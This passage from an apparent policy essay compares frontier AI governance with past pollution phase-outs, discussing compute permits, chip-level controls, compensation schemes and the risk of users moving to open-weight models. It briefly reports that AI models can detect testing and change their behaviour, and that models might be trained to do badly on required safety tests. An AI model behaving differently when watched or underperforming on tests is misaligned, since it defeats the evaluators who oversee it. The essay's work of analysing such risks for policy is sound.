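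It is hard to check whether a model meets the standard. A chemist can count the chlorine atoms in a refrigerant, but Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. A rule could therefore reward developers for passing tests without making their models safer. Chemists also knew in 1987 which molecules to work on, whereas AI researchers do not know whether any current design will lead to a safe and highly capable system.

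In a 2026 World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes tradable permits. A regulator would cap the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs, and developers would need permits for their share. Independent evaluators would set a multiplier for each developer, so those with better safeguards would need fewer permits.

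Suppose two developers each want to use 100 units of computing power, and a permit costs £1 million. The developer with good safeguards has a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs 80 permits and pays £80 million. The other has a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs 150 permits and pays £150 million. The second would save £70 million by matching the first's safeguards, so it will match them if the work costs less than that.

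This resembles the trade in lead rights between American refineries, except that lead was the pollutant itself and computing power is only an input. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using computing power alone, because it doesn't reflect how many people use a model or for what, and suggests it as a first filter for deciding which companies to examine. Developers also learn to get the same abilities from less computing power, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects this progress to make any fixed threshold outdated. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years an unchanged cap would allow abilities that had required eight times as much computing power at the start.

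Christoph acknowledges that developers could split a large training run to stay below the threshold, as some fuel blenders exploited the lead rules. The multiplier is the weakest part, since a developer could save millions by influencing the evaluators. The cap also has to be tight. Christoph credits the European carbon market with cutting the emissions it covers by about 47 per cent, but for years its permits were too cheap to move Britain from coal to gas.

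The details of a permit scheme determine which substitutes it would encourage. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a limit on the computing power that companies use to run models for consumers, with no limit on training. That would reward efficient models, which might be no safer than the ones they replaced.

### A component that blocks the harmful version

Catalytic converters helped to remove lead from petrol because lead ruined them. The closest AI equivalent may be a computer chip that blocks the training of certain models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could stop training when a model exceeded a limit on computing power or failed a required test. Governments could encourage the use of these chips by controlling who gets them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that only countries that join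 a regulatory scheme should receive the latest chips, a rule that would work like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

The analogy is weak because lead damaged a converter without anyone having to identify it, whereas a chip would have to recognise a dangerous model or rely on a test that did. Stopping developers from training models to do badly on such tests is, according to the hardware proposal, a very difficult open problem. People could also keep using older chips without the controls to run models they had already downloaded. Old cars similarly delayed the end of leaded fuel, but models, unlike cars, can be copied for free.

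### Paying users, companies and citizens

Payments helped Germany and Spain close coal stations and mines. A government could likewise pay the developer of a withdrawn AI model, or help the model's users switch. Paying developers is risky because a company might make money by releasing a dangerous model and then agreeing to withdraw it. A cut-off date like the Multilateral Fund's would help only with models already on sale.

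Compensating users is more promising if there are few of them and a substitute exists. If 1,000 hospitals and small firms each needed £120,000 to change supplier, the cost would be £120 million. If they had to replace AI with people, the payments would have to continue every year, and the money would not help where there were no trained staff to hire.

A government could also share AI's profits with the public. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap the production of computing power and robots, auction permits to build them and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. The money would compensate people who lose work, but ownership of the computers and robots would stay concentrated. The dividend could also give voters a stake in AI. If it rose whenever the government sold more permits, they might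 oppose a tighter cap, much as coal regions defended their mines.

### When users move to a less safe model

Withdrawing a model can do harm if its users switch to one with weaker safeguards. The most likely replacements of this kind are open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Anyone can download a copy, remove its safeguards and keep using it.

Open models are close behind the best closed ones. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Later estimates vary with the ability tested. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares general test scores, while *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines hacking. The American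 government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI lists its newer estimates in *Open-weight models*.

| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General (GLM-5.2) | 3.4 months |
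| CAISI, July 2026 | General (GLM-5.2) | About 6 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

Withdrawing the best closed model might therefore keep its abilities from determined users for only a few months. Price may also draw users to open models. AISI calculated from advertised prices that, for tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 would cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12.

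Safeguards can differ greatly between models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks on offensive hacking or dangerous biology set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed the public release of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. But a company cannot enforce such controls on copies that people run themselves.

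The lag may be longer for the most dangerous abilities. In July 2026, American and British officials tested Kimi K3, another open model, on 41 hacking tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so 20 times on average with their safeguards off. The closed models' lead may not last. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

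Suppose each user of a faulty model causes an average of 2 units of harm a year. Users who move to a safer model cause 1 unit, and those who move to an open model without safeguards cause 5. Withdrawing the faulty model reduces harm only if fewer than a quarter of users move to the open model. Even a smaller share could increase total harm if those users were mostly people with bad intentions, who have the most to gain from a model that never refuses.

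Open models can also be a fallback. A hospital that has downloaded one can keep using it if its usual supplier fails or a foreign government cuts off access. But if the open model turns out to be faulty, its developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

A regulator that plans to withdraw a closed model can reduce the risk by arranging a replacement first. The supplier's previous model may be the best temporary choice if it doesn't have the same fault. Customers would lose some performance, but they could keep most of their software, and the supplier could still monitor misuse and correct new problems. If only one ability is dangerous, such as finding security flaws, the regulator could restrict that ability, and ordinary users would have little reason to switch models.
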